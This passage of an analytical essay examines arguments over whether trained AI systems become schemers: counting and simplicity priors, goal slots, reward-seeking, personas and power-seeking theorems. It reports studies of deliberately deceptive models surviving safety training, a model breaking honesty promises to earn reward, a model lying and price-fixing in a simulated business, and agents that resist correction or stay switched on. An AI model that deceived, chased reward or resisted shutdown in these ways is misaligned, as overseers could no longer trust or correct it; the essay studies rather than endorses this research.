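Scherlis and Belrose also poisoned an image network with 3.4 million weights and found that it had a smaller region than the ordinary network. They could detect the difference even on training images where the two networks behaved alike, and they hope such measurements might one day reveal scheming or other hidden behaviour. However, the simplest version of the method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, and although they improved on it, they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth. They call the results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but think that confirming any particular version of it will take more work.

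Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some researchers apply to neural networks, measures how quickly the same regions shrink as the loss limit tightens. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c approaches zero, V(c) shrinks roughly as c^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region is 2√c wide, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, it is 2c^(1/4) wide, so λ is 1/4. At c = 0.0001, the second region is ten times as wide as the first. A lower λ means that the weights can vary more without affecting the fit, so researchers treat networks with a lower λ as simpler.

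If every one of N weights matters in the ordinary way, λ is N/2, and studies of trained networks usually find a lower value. For Pythia, however, Scherlis and Belrose found that volume shrank at about the N/2 rate. They suspect the reason is that they measured changes in the model's predictions instead of its loss, or the distribution they used to define volume, so how simple a trained language model appears may depend partly on what is measured.

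### From functions to goals

These studies compare functions on small tasks or estimate the size of the region around one whole network. None of them measures the volume of networks with a given goal. That would require deciding which networks share the goal and adding up the regions around all of them, including networks that no training run has produced. The distribution of random initial weights may also be the wrong baseline for an AI assistant, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights.

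Poisoned networks are the closest here to a schemer, since they perform perfectly in training and badly elsewhere. But a poisoned network has to get some images right and very similar ones wrong, with no general rule to separate them, which probably explains its small volume. A schemer could follow a general rule, working out whether good behaviour serves its goal and acting accordingly. The small volume of poisoned networks is therefore only weak evidence that schemers also have a small volume. The volume of schemers depends partly on how simply a network can represent a schemer's goal compared with the goal its developers intended.

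## Whether counts weighted by simplicity still favour unintended goals

Hubinger and Byrnes give simpler possibilities more weight in their counts, so how simply a network can represent a goal matters a great deal to them. In a reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has given talks on the argument for scheming, explains that he is counting programs, or settings of a network's weights.

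He gives the example of a few data points that lie on a straight line. Counting every function equally favours memorising the points, as it did with the addition problems. Suppose we count 100-bit programs instead. If a program for the line takes 30 bits, the other 70 can hold comments or junk that never runs, so 2^70 programs compute the line. If storing the points takes 60 bits, the other 40 determine what happens elsewhere, so 2^40 programs memorise the points. About a billion times as many programs compute the line as memorise the points, even though the line is a single function and the memorising programs compute perhaps a trillion different functions.

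So this kind of count correctly predicts that networks generalise, and the parody about overfitting does not apply to it. Hubinger thinks the absence of overfitting is the reason to expect scheming. If training prefers short rules that explain a lot of data, then "work out what the trainers want and do it, for the sake of some later goal" might be such a rule.

### Shorter descriptions leave more bits free

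Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular k-bit program comes up with probability 2^−k, so every extra bit halves its chance. If the program runs on a general-purpose computer, theorists call this weighting the universal prior, and they call prediction with it Solomonoff induction. Belrose and Hubinger disagree about whether this weighting counts as indifference, which is mostly a question of wording. Belrose objects that a rule so heavily tilted towards short programs is not indifference, and Hubinger answers that it starts from equal chances for each bit and the tilt follows from that.

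Byrnes applies the same idea to goals. The counting argument is that a list of possible goals starting with aardvarks and abacuses is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness. A simplicity argument is that "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that stops at "the goal is" will take its goal from whatever random bits come next in memory. The short specification has a high weight because it covers so many goals, so the two arguments are two ways of calculating the same sum.

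Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify, and the only alternatives are 2^10 = 1,024 unintended goals that take 25 bits each. If we count every goal equally, the intended goal has a 1 in 1,025 chance. If we weight by simplicity, the intended goal has a weight of 2^−20 and each of the others has a weight of 2^−25, so it is 32 times as likely as any one of them. But the others have a combined weight of 2^10 × 2^−25 = 2^−15, which is 32 times the weight of the intended goal. The chance of an unintended goal is therefore 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

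Counting every 25-bit string equally gives the same answer. The intended goal fixes the first 20 bits and leaves five free, so 32 strings specify it, compared with 1,024 for the unintended goals. If there are 2^m unintended goals and each takes d more bits than the intended one, together they outweigh it whenever m is greater than d. If the 1,024 unintended goals took 35 bits each instead of 25, the intended goal would be ahead by 32 to 1. Weighting by simplicity can therefore favour either side, depending on m and d.

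One critic of weighted counts asks what the counting still contributes. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6. A defender replied that you can count unequal things if you multiply each number by its weight. That is true, but the coin example also shows how quickly evidence can outweigh a count. The 1,000 tosses multiply the odds that the chance of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.5 by more than 500 million.

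### Goals that the data cannot separate

Training data might do the same to unintended goals. If it rules out all but one of the 1,024, the intended goal becomes 32 times as likely as the one that remains. But Hubinger's argument is about goals that the data cannot rule out, and all 1,024 would remain if each would lead a system to scheme.

Hubinger describes a system with a model of the world, a search procedure for finding plans, and an objective. He assumes that schemers and non-schemers need the same world model and search procedure, so only the length of the objective matters. The simplest intended objective takes a bits. Giving the system some long-term objective takes l bits, and specifying which one takes b more. Any particular long-term objective therefore takes l + b bits, which may well be more than a. But the last b bits can be anything without affecting behaviour in training,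 so the 2^b long-term objectives have a combined weight of 2^b × 2^−(l+b) = 2^−l. Together they outweigh the simplest intended objective if l is less than a. In the earlier example, l is 15, b is 10 and a is 20.

Hubinger assumes here, for the sake of argument, that the intended objective is simpler than any particular schemer's, though he thinks the reverse is more likely. He also calls the three-part system unrealistic, and offers it mainly to show that a counting argument can predict both scheming and good generalisation.

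The sum includes only one goal for non-schemers, which seems too few. Many things correlate closely with reward, and a system that wanted one of them right now could score as well as a schemer. If there were 64 such goals at 20 bits each, together they would be twice as likely as the 1,024 schemers. Hubinger accepted this point when another commenter raised it. Most of those 64 goals would also be unintended, but some might be safe in practice, for example because they concern only the task at hand. Unintended goals could therefore be far more likely than the intended one without schemers being more likely than everything else combined.

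### The cost of the extra reasoning

The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A speed prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones, so it would penalise the extra reasoning that scheming takes, such as tracking both what is true and what to tell the trainers. One simple version adds a one-bit penalty each time a program's running time doubles. Under that rule, the schemers in the example would lose their five-bit lead if scheming made the system take 32 times as long to run. If scheming added only 2 per cent to the running time, their lead would shrink by about 0.03 bits.

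In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith judges that schemers' extra reasoning counts against them more than their simpler goals count in their favour. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. Such chains seem less difficult for models that write out their reasoning before answering, since each written step can build on the last.

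Byrnes grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, but thinks the resulting penalty could be minuscule. He also thinks critics sometimes penalize schemers for abilities that any powerful AI would have. The argument concerns systems that training has already made capable of planning far ahead and deceiving people, so only the computation needed to use those abilities should count against scheming. It doesn't matter that hardly any random network has them, or that early language models lacked them. Byrnes agrees that counting goals provides negligible evidence of danger from a system that isn't capable of scheming.

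Hubinger offers some experimental evidence about the burden of this extra reasoning. He and his colleagues deliberately trained language models to reason deceptively, then gave them safety training that rewarded good behaviour. Small models lost the deceptive reasoning, but large ones kept it. So in large models, at least, the extra reasoning was not enough of a burden for further training to remove it. Another commenter objected that the researchers had trained the deception in directly, and that further training might affect it differently if a model had developed it in pursuit of some other goal. This objection seems fair. The result bears on whether scheming would persist once a model had learned it, and much less on whether ordinary training would produce it.

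### Simple in which language?

A goal's length in bits depends on the language used to describe it. Belrose and Pope complain that people who call schemers' goals simple rarely specify a language. If the language gives short descriptions to likely goals, then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't argue that a goal is likely because it is simple. If the language is a different one, we need a reason to think training favours goals with short descriptions in that language.

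They offer a second parody. A network that overfits could output the same constant for every new input, and a constant is about as simple as a function gets, so a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting. This parody is less convincing than the first because, as Carlsmith points out, fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function is not simple. The program would have to contain the training answers as well as the constant.

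The choice of language is still a difficulty. A program can translate between any two general-purpose languages, so switching languages changes the length of a description by at most the length of the translator. That hardly matters for a description of a billion bits, but it could change which of two descriptions is shorter if one is 20 bits and the other 25. In the example, a language that added six bits to every unintended goal and none to the intended one would put the intended goal ahead by 2 to 1.

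The answer therefore depends on which goals are simple for a trained network. Belrose denies that deep learning resembles Solomonoff induction in any meaningful way. Lucius, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, sketches a case that it does, very roughly. If the function being fitted can act somewhat like a general-purpose computer with limited resources, then fitting it by stochastic gradient descent may approximate Solomonoff induction with little compute. Lucius admits that much of the derivation is not rigorous. The volume measurements on small networks also showed a preference for simple functions, but nobody has extended them to goals. Hubinger thinks researchers understand the space of weights too poorly to count goals in it, so he uses bit strings because he can reason about them.

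Pretraining may greatly change how long a goal's description needs to be. Defining honesty from scratch, in terms of particles or pixels, would take an enormous number of bits. But a model that has learned from human writing probably already represents honesty, so a goal only has to point to that representation. If a network had about a million concepts, 20 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. If a machine has already learned human values for another purpose, the old worry that they are too complicated for it to hit on by chance is much weaker.

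However, pretraining also gives other concepts short descriptions. If a model can specify honesty in 20 bits, it can presumably specify paperclips, or whatever the graders will rate highly, in about 20 bits too. Hubinger has suggested that scheming is less likely in a model that has only had pretraining, partly because predicting text is a simple goal. A commenter replied that a goal's simplicity should be measured in terms of the model's own picture of the world, where close stand-ins for reward could be just as simple. Pretraining probably narrows the gap between l and a, and could reverse it, but a short description of the intended goal is not enough to favour it over unintended ones.

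### Good generalisation is routine

The critic who gave the example of the coin also objects more broadly that networks routinely generalise as people want. A language model trained on English examples of following instructions will follow instructions in other languages too, though countless other rules fit the English examples equally well. When a network does learn the wrong thing, the remedy can be easy. One game-playing agent ran to the right instead of fetching a coin until researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of its training levels. If unwanted rules outweighed wanted ones under every sensible weighting, image classifiers, speech synthesisers and chatbots should not work.

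The defender maintained that, under any reasonable weighting, most of the weight lies on rules that fit the training data but generalise in ways we don't want. As a claim about deep learning in general, this is hard to square with how well products built on it work. It is more plausible as a claim about the goals of very capable systems, but the defender then has to explain why goals should be different.

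Networks may generalise as intended on ordinary tasks partly because developers get many attempts. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that networks have no built-in tendency to do what humans want. Instead, people have learned to guess how networks will generalise, and when they guess wrong they collect more varied data and try again. With a schemer, they might not notice that they had guessed wrong. Some patterns that people don't notice can also be simple for networks to learn. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on faint textures that predict the right label but that no person would use. A network's behaviour can therefore be regular, and even predictable to someone who understood training well enough, without being what the developer intended.

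Even people who take the count seriously may end up giving it little influence. In the May 2026 discussion, the critic who imagined choosing a transformer's weights at random put the chance that a superintelligent network made this way would be friendly at about 1 in 10^9999. The critic put the chance at perhaps 20 per cent for a network built on a pretrained model, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. The critic made these numbers up for illustration, but they imply that the chance of getting a friendly network depends almost entirely on training.

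### Which premises can researchers measure?

For a count weighted by simplicity to favour schemers, it must take fewer bits to give a pretrained network some long-term goal than to give it the intended one, and this difference must outweigh the extra reasoning that scheming requires. There must also not be too many other goals that earn high reward without scheming. A critic needs to show only that one of these premises fails badly.

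The computation used by the extra reasoning looks the easiest to measure, at least in part. Researchers can compare how much computation a model needs to answer a question honestly and to answer it while pursuing a hidden aim. They could also estimate relative simplicity without defining it, by training many copies of a pretrained model on examples that fit two goals equally well, then recording which goal each copy pursues when the two call for different behaviour. This second method works only for goals that researchers can tell apart with a test, so it misses schemers that recognise the test and the many long-term goals that no researcher would think to test for.

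## Whether a trained network has a goal

Hubinger's calculations assumed a system whose objective can change while its world model and search procedure stay the same. Carlsmith notes that some discussions of scheming take this for granted, as if a network had a "goal-achieving engine" that immediately pursues whatever goal is put in a separate "goal slot". If training produces networks like this, it makes sense to ask how likely each goal is to end up in the slot.

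A network might instead have learned many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. Such an office program might have one routine for matching invoice numbers and another for closing any window that covers an invoice. We could sum up its behaviour as "sorting invoices", but no part of it would store that goal, and changing a single entry could not make it compute digits of pi.

### The case against a goal slot

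In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope call the first picture goal realism and argue instead for goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is only a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. This view bears on the defence that the principle of indifference applies to goals but not to behaviour. That defence resembles the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle only to whatever is most basic in an explanation, and the defence fails if behaviour is more basic than goals.

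One of their arguments is that goal slots are inefficient. An engine that works with any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might be needed for another, and it can't use shortcuts that suit only one task. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who concludes that we shouldn't expect full separation between goal and engine by default. This argument is convincing for a program that only sorts invoices, but less so for a language model, because developers train it on a wide variety of tasks and want it to do whatever the next user asks.

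Belrose and Pope also argue that an objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate operation plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its behaviour depends on both the plans generated and how it scores them. If it considers vastly more plans, it will probably find one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgery, because nothing in past records of lawsuits would give that plan an especially good score.

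The example shows that finding an objective inside a network would not be enough to predict its behaviour. But the planner in the example only scores descriptions of plans by how closely they resemble past cases. A system that predicted each plan's results and chose on that basis could choose blackmail if blackmail would work.

Belrose and Pope's third argument starts from an example by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small black dots catch equally many flies wherever the dots are flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog has a goal with such precise content. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them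 a precise goal, and gradient descent has the same task with networks.

However, if someone flicks black pellets past the frog, it will either snap at them or not. Belrose and Pope hold that two agents with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. So reductionism replaces the question of which goal a network has with the question of what it will do in situations unlike its training. Belrose and Pope agree that much of this is unknown, but they predict that a network will pursue goals in roughly the way its training data illustrate.

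### Goals that come from the prompt

Some AI safety researchers doubt that a system could complete a long project with only a collection of habits. Suppose a company asks a system to build a factory over two years. Nobody can write out the whole plan in advance, because each refused permit or late delivery changes what has to be done next. To succeed, the system has to keep redirecting its work towards a finished factory after each setback. On this view, wanting the factory means nothing more than doing this, however the network stores the goal.

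A reductionist can accept this, but it doesn't follow that training gave the system a goal of its own. A system that is good at working out what would help a factory might do the same for a hospital if someone asked it to. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, asked to maximise profit in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, but its instructions had supplied the goal. People could also train a system for a six-month project by rating each hour of its work. That system might finish the project while aiming only at good hourly ratings, though training it this way might also make it worse at the project.

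*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how a language model represents a goal it takes from a prompt. The researchers gave a 64-layer model a list of small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They looked for a representation of the next task in the output of the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. They took the combined output of 122 heads several tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began writing the code, and inserted it into a separate run of the model. The model then described the upcoming task correctly about 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted the same output into a half-written program in another language, the model carried out the task there about 87 per cent of the time on average.

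This looks a lot like a goal slot, since the same content produces different code in different settings. But Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model keeps rereading the list in the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than storing the task and carrying it forward. When they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time. Blocking the original 122 heads from reading the prompt did little harm, apparently because other heads took over, so no single place holds the goal. In this model, training seems to have produced machinery for pursuing a written goal. The experiment doesn't show whether training also gave the model longer-lasting goals that are not stated in any prompt.

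A model given a goal in its prompt can also act out of habit. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through small text mazes to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still reached the target in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. It may have a habit of fetching keys, or it may have misjudged whether the key would matter. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone often can't settle such questions. They therefore trained probes to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze that was broadly consistent with the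 model's moves.

### What reward does to the weights

Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target is also about habits, and it starts from how the update works. In the simplest policy gradient method, the network takes an action a in a situation s and gets a reward R, and the update is w → w + ηR∇log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to a. The gradient points in the direction that makes a more likely, and the reward only determines how far the weights move along it.

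Suppose a robot picks up a piece of trash with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise drives past. The single weight w starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50 per cent. If the learning rate η is 1 and the robot picks up the trash for a reward of 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 73 per cent. If the robot drives past and gets no reward, w stays the same, however large the reward for picking up the trash would have been. The robot never receives the reward R as an input, so it can learn to get reward without representing it.

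Textbooks prove that some reinforcement learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs don't cover realistic training, because they need conditions such as trying every action often enough. Someone who has never taken a drug isn't addicted to it, however rewarding it would be. Training can also select agents that get a lot of reward without making reward their goal. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't organise their lives around that.

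Turner has since withdrawn the 2022 assumption that a system would have no thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and so none for training to strengthen. A language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning starts. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal. Exploiting a badly written test doesn't count as pursuing the signal, since a system can do that without caring about the reward.

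Recent results show that some models track what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. For a version from late in training, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the other copy did so 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

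This is hard to explain if reinforcement learning strengthened only habits of good coding. But it doesn't refute Turner's prediction, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Three motives that earn the same reward

The behavioral selection model is an account of training that allows for both habits and goals. It treats a network as a collection of patterns of thought, which gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads training to reinforce them. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the system expects to bring about some result. That result can be as distant as a world full of paperclips or as immediate as a closing bracket, so the model doesn't assume that the network contains a goal.

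Consider a coding agent whose training reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from an automated grader. Its actions determine the tests passed and the grader's score, and these determine the reward. The reward affects how much influence the responsible pattern has in the finished system, and that influence affects what happens in the world afterwards. Motivations can aim at different points along this chain and still lead to the same code:

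- A reward-seeker aims at the reward, so it writes code that passes the tests and pleases the grader.
- A schemer aims at something that comes after training, such as paperclips. It needs influence to get them and reward to get influence, so it writes the same code.
- A patchwork has one drive to pass tests and another to please the grader. If the drives have the right relative strengths, it also writes the same code.

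The motivation the developer intended may score lower than the other three. If one test in ten accepts only a wrong answer, an agent that cares only about correct code passes nine, while agents with the other three motivations pass all ten. Every such mistake in the reward lowers the intended motivation's score relative to the others.

However, the other three can't be distinguished by their rewards, because the same code gets the same score. Suppose the odds of getting a reward-seeker, a schemer or a patchwork are 6 to 1 to 3 before we take reward into account. If all three always earn the same reward, selection for reward won't change those odds, even over a million more episodes. The odds have to come from inductive bias.

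Real systems won't match this exactly. A schemer that misjudges whether someone is watching may give itself away and lose reward. A patchwork of drives may do badly on a new kind of task that none of them covers, while a reward-seeker can work out what the grader rewards. Varied training therefore tends to strengthen the more general motivation, but if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few drives may be enough. Training also stops well short of the best possible score. A system that gets caught cheating early may never try a subtler cheat that would have earned reward, so a motivation that doesn't earn the most reward can survive.

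### Characters as a source of goals

The persona selection model is an account of the inductive bias that pretraining creates. To predict human writing, a network has to model people and fictional characters who pursue goals. Marks and colleagues suggest that later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. It would also explain why the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since a character who writes bad code on request is only following instructions.

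They expect training to reuse these characters because that is simpler than building a goal-directed system from scratch. But reinforcement learning has produced superhuman Go players from random weights, without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a character. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a network trained to keep users engaged learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then act to increase engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it.

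Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that was about to report the result of a coin flip. Heads meant the model would get a task it likes, and tails meant it would be asked to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across variants of the experiment, the network typically chose the two about equally often before it was trained to play the Assistant. So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. That could mean the network itself has acquired those preferences, or only that the character's traits influence everything the network writes.

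A character also may not last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that a model trained to follow written principles still learned to break them during later reinforcement learning, although some of the trained traits survived. Even when a character is stable, its behavior can be hard to predict from a list of its traits. Two assistants might both value being helpful and avoiding harm, and differ only in which value they put first when the two conflict.

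### One draw or many

If networks have goal slots, we can say almost literally that training draws a goal. It does so once, and every copy of the finished network has that goal. It then makes sense to add up the probabilities of the goals that favour power.

If a network is a collection of habits, training draws a pattern of behaviour rather than a goal, so the proportion of possible goals that favour power is little help in predicting what the network will do. The office program, for example, might close the six o'clock shutdown notice because it closes every window that covers an invoice. This habit would keep the program running, but it wouldn't lead the program to copy itself to another computer or deceive the staff, as a goal it needed more time to achieve might.

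When the goal comes from the prompt or from a character, each use of the system may be a new draw. What people ask for then matters as much as what training favours, and even a small probability can matter a great deal. If a model adopted a power-seeking character in one conversation in a million, it would do so about a thousand times in a billion conversations. Those thousand characters would not automatically share a goal or know about each other, whereas copies of a network with a power-seeking goal in its goal slot would all pursue the same goal.

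## The argument from retargetable training

Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems are about agents that act optimally for a given reward function, which trained networks rarely do outside very simple environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. Their paper is the main attempt to turn a claim about most possible goals into a claim about training. They count the possible settings of a process that produces decisions, such as the rewards a developer could enter before training a network. This count makes sense even if the network has no goal slot, or no goal at all.

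### Six versions of Pac-Man's values

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves a character through a maze and avoids ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the game to one choice with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent in some order. There are six possible orders:

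| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

The top row favours death. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's gives the second row, and swapping it with the apple's instead gives the third. Both favour survival. The same two swaps turn the other row that favours death into the last two rows. So for every assignment that favours death, there are two that favour survival.

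The six rows form an orbit, the set of all versions of a setting we can get by swapping values between outcomes. For any three different values, survival is best in four of the six versions in the orbit.

An agent can tend to survive without choosing the best ending. One that always chooses the worst ending also survives in four versions out of six. One that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two versions and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected value of each option.

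Even an agent that ignores the values and picks an ending at random survives two times in three. Pressing buttons at random, by contrast, would probably get Pac-Man eaten. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

### The theorem

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and survival, and let θ be a setting of the process. We write p(A | θ) for the probability that the process leads to an outcome in A when its setting is θ. The process is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every orbit has n rearrangements that meet two conditions:

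- Each rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely into an allowed setting that makes B more likely.
- Two different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

The paper's central theorem is that, if a process is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

(number of settings with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number of settings with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ)).

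To prove this, suppose m settings in an orbit favour A. Applying one of the rearrangements gives m settings that favour B, and these are all different because the rearrangement is reversible. Each further rearrangement gives m settings we have not already counted, so at least n × m settings favour B. In the Pac-Man orbit, m and n are both 2, and four settings favour survival.

The condition about overlaps is necessary. Turner and Tadepalli construct an orbit in which three settings favour death, and each can be changed by two different swaps into a setting that favours survival. But those six swaps produce only three different settings, so the orbit has as many settings that favour death as survival.

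When B contains far more outcomes than A, n can be very large. The 2022 paper proves Turner and colleagues' 2021 conjecture that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then at least 500 times as many reward functions favour going right.

The setting also doesn't have to describe anything the agent wants. For example, suppose a program takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. This program is five-fold retargetable from death to survival, since we can swap the 1 for any of the other five. The theorem can therefore apply to a network made entirely of habits, if changing the setting changes what the network does.

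### From choosing to training

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to training by treating the reward function as the setting and the trained policy as the result. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. They count a policy as seeking power if it moves to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions.

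Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose a simple learning algorithm gets 100 trials, explores at random on one trial in five, and then settles on whichever action gave the highest reward. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − 0.2/4)^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If we move the highest reward to a different action, the algorithm will almost always learn that action instead. They prove that an algorithm like this is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions, so most versions of the reward train it to do something other than go down.

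Turner and Tadepalli ask us to suppose that the agent will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the rewards are for single actions, most versions of the reward train an agent that does something else and dies. If the rewards are for what happens later, most versions make it best to climb down and live. Counting versions of the reward therefore gives opposite predictions, depending on what the rewards are attached to. They think training that is retargetable only over actions is less worrying, but also less useful.

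They next consider a reward for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds at the end. The setting is now four numbers, one for each kind of item. The deep Q-network, an algorithm from 2015 that learned to play many Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of these rewards. Swapping the numbers can't get it out, so it isn't retargetable in this sense.

Suppose the first room contains only a key, and a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, or the agent would have gone to get the sword. Training with the two rewards swapped would therefore produce an agent that leaves. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can reliably get both items, since it would leave the room regardless of which was worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore,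 an algorithm that had recently solved the game, to be even more retargetable. They reached these conclusions by analysing the game, not by training agents on swapped rewards.

The strength of the tendency depends on how the developer writes the reward. If every possible screen after 1,000 steps has its own reward, n is very large, because far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If each kind of item has one reward, the argument about the key and the sword shows only that at least as many settings lead the agent to leave as to stay. Developers usually reward a few features of what happened, such as whether the code passed its tests, so the very large ratios probably have little bearing on the rewards they use.

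### More capable training

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. A method that can train a robot for many different tasks is more useful than one that can only train it to clean rooms. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, any reasonable method can train an agent to stay at the start if that earns the reward, but only a very good method could also train it to finish the game if the developer rewarded that instead.

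They think the same will happen outside games. A method that can train agents to bring about almost any outcome can also train them to bring about outcomes that require power. More outcomes are available to an agent that stays switched on and keeps its options open, so most reward settings would then produce agents that do so. In 2022 they said existing agents weren't dangerous because those agents couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions at all. This explanation gets weaker as agents improve, so their conjecture should become easier to test.

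Turner drew a stronger conclusion in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes both sets of theorems. According to its abstract, since most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Going from "most" to "very probably" treats the agent's goal as typical of possible goals. Turner also estimated about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, though this estimate did not come from the theorems alone.

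### Developers choose the reward

The theorem compares all the settings in an orbit, but a developer uses only one of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the results as tendencies across possible objectives, "not facts about any fixed agent". Thorstad similarly calls facts about rearranged values "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has.

Suppose the company wants its office program to finish the day's list and shut down at six, and rewards exactly that. Most rearrangements of this reward might train a program that stays on, but the company has no reason to use them. If its training method is highly retargetable, the reward it chose will strongly influence the result. Retargetability could therefore make it easier to train a program that shuts down. It would be harder to correct a method that produced the same program regardless of the reward.

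Retargetability is a concern only if developers often choose rewards that favour power, deliberately or by mistake. Turner once argued that the more ways there are to get an objective wrong, the more likely it is that developers have got it wrong. This is partly right, because nobody can foresee everything that a reward will encourage, and many profitable tasks go better with more resources. But developers don't make mistakes by randomly swapping the rewards for different outcomes. A company that rewards its program for each invoice it processes may end up with a program that invents invoices. The company is much less likely to accidentally swap the value of a processed invoice with the value of a flooded office.

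### Outcomes that never occur in training

Turner and Tadepalli point out that if an agent never gets out of the first room, the rewards in the other rooms can't affect what it learns. This explains why the deep Q-network is stuck, and it also limits what we can conclude from the theorem about dangerous systems. If the office program never locks the operators out during training, the company could change the reward for locking them out from minus a million to plus a million and still get the same program.

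Systems do not seize control of important institutions during ordinary training runs, so swapping the reward for doing so with the reward for a harmless outcome would not retarget training in the way the theorem requires. Whether a trained system would seek that kind of power depends on how it generalizes to situations where it never received a reward.

To cover those situations, Turner and Tadepalli add an argument that they call speculation. A very capable agent may come to pursue goals that it represents internally. Different reward settings would probably give it different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, developers could retarget the agent's goals by changing the reward, and most settings would give it goals that favour power.

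Different rewards plausibly often lead to different goals, but the theorem also requires that rearranging the rewards move the agent from goals that don't favour power to goals that do. Two reward settings could also leave a network with the same goal. For example, an agent rewarded mainly for keys and another rewarded mainly for swords might both learn to pick up whatever item is nearest.

### Training that is hard to retarget

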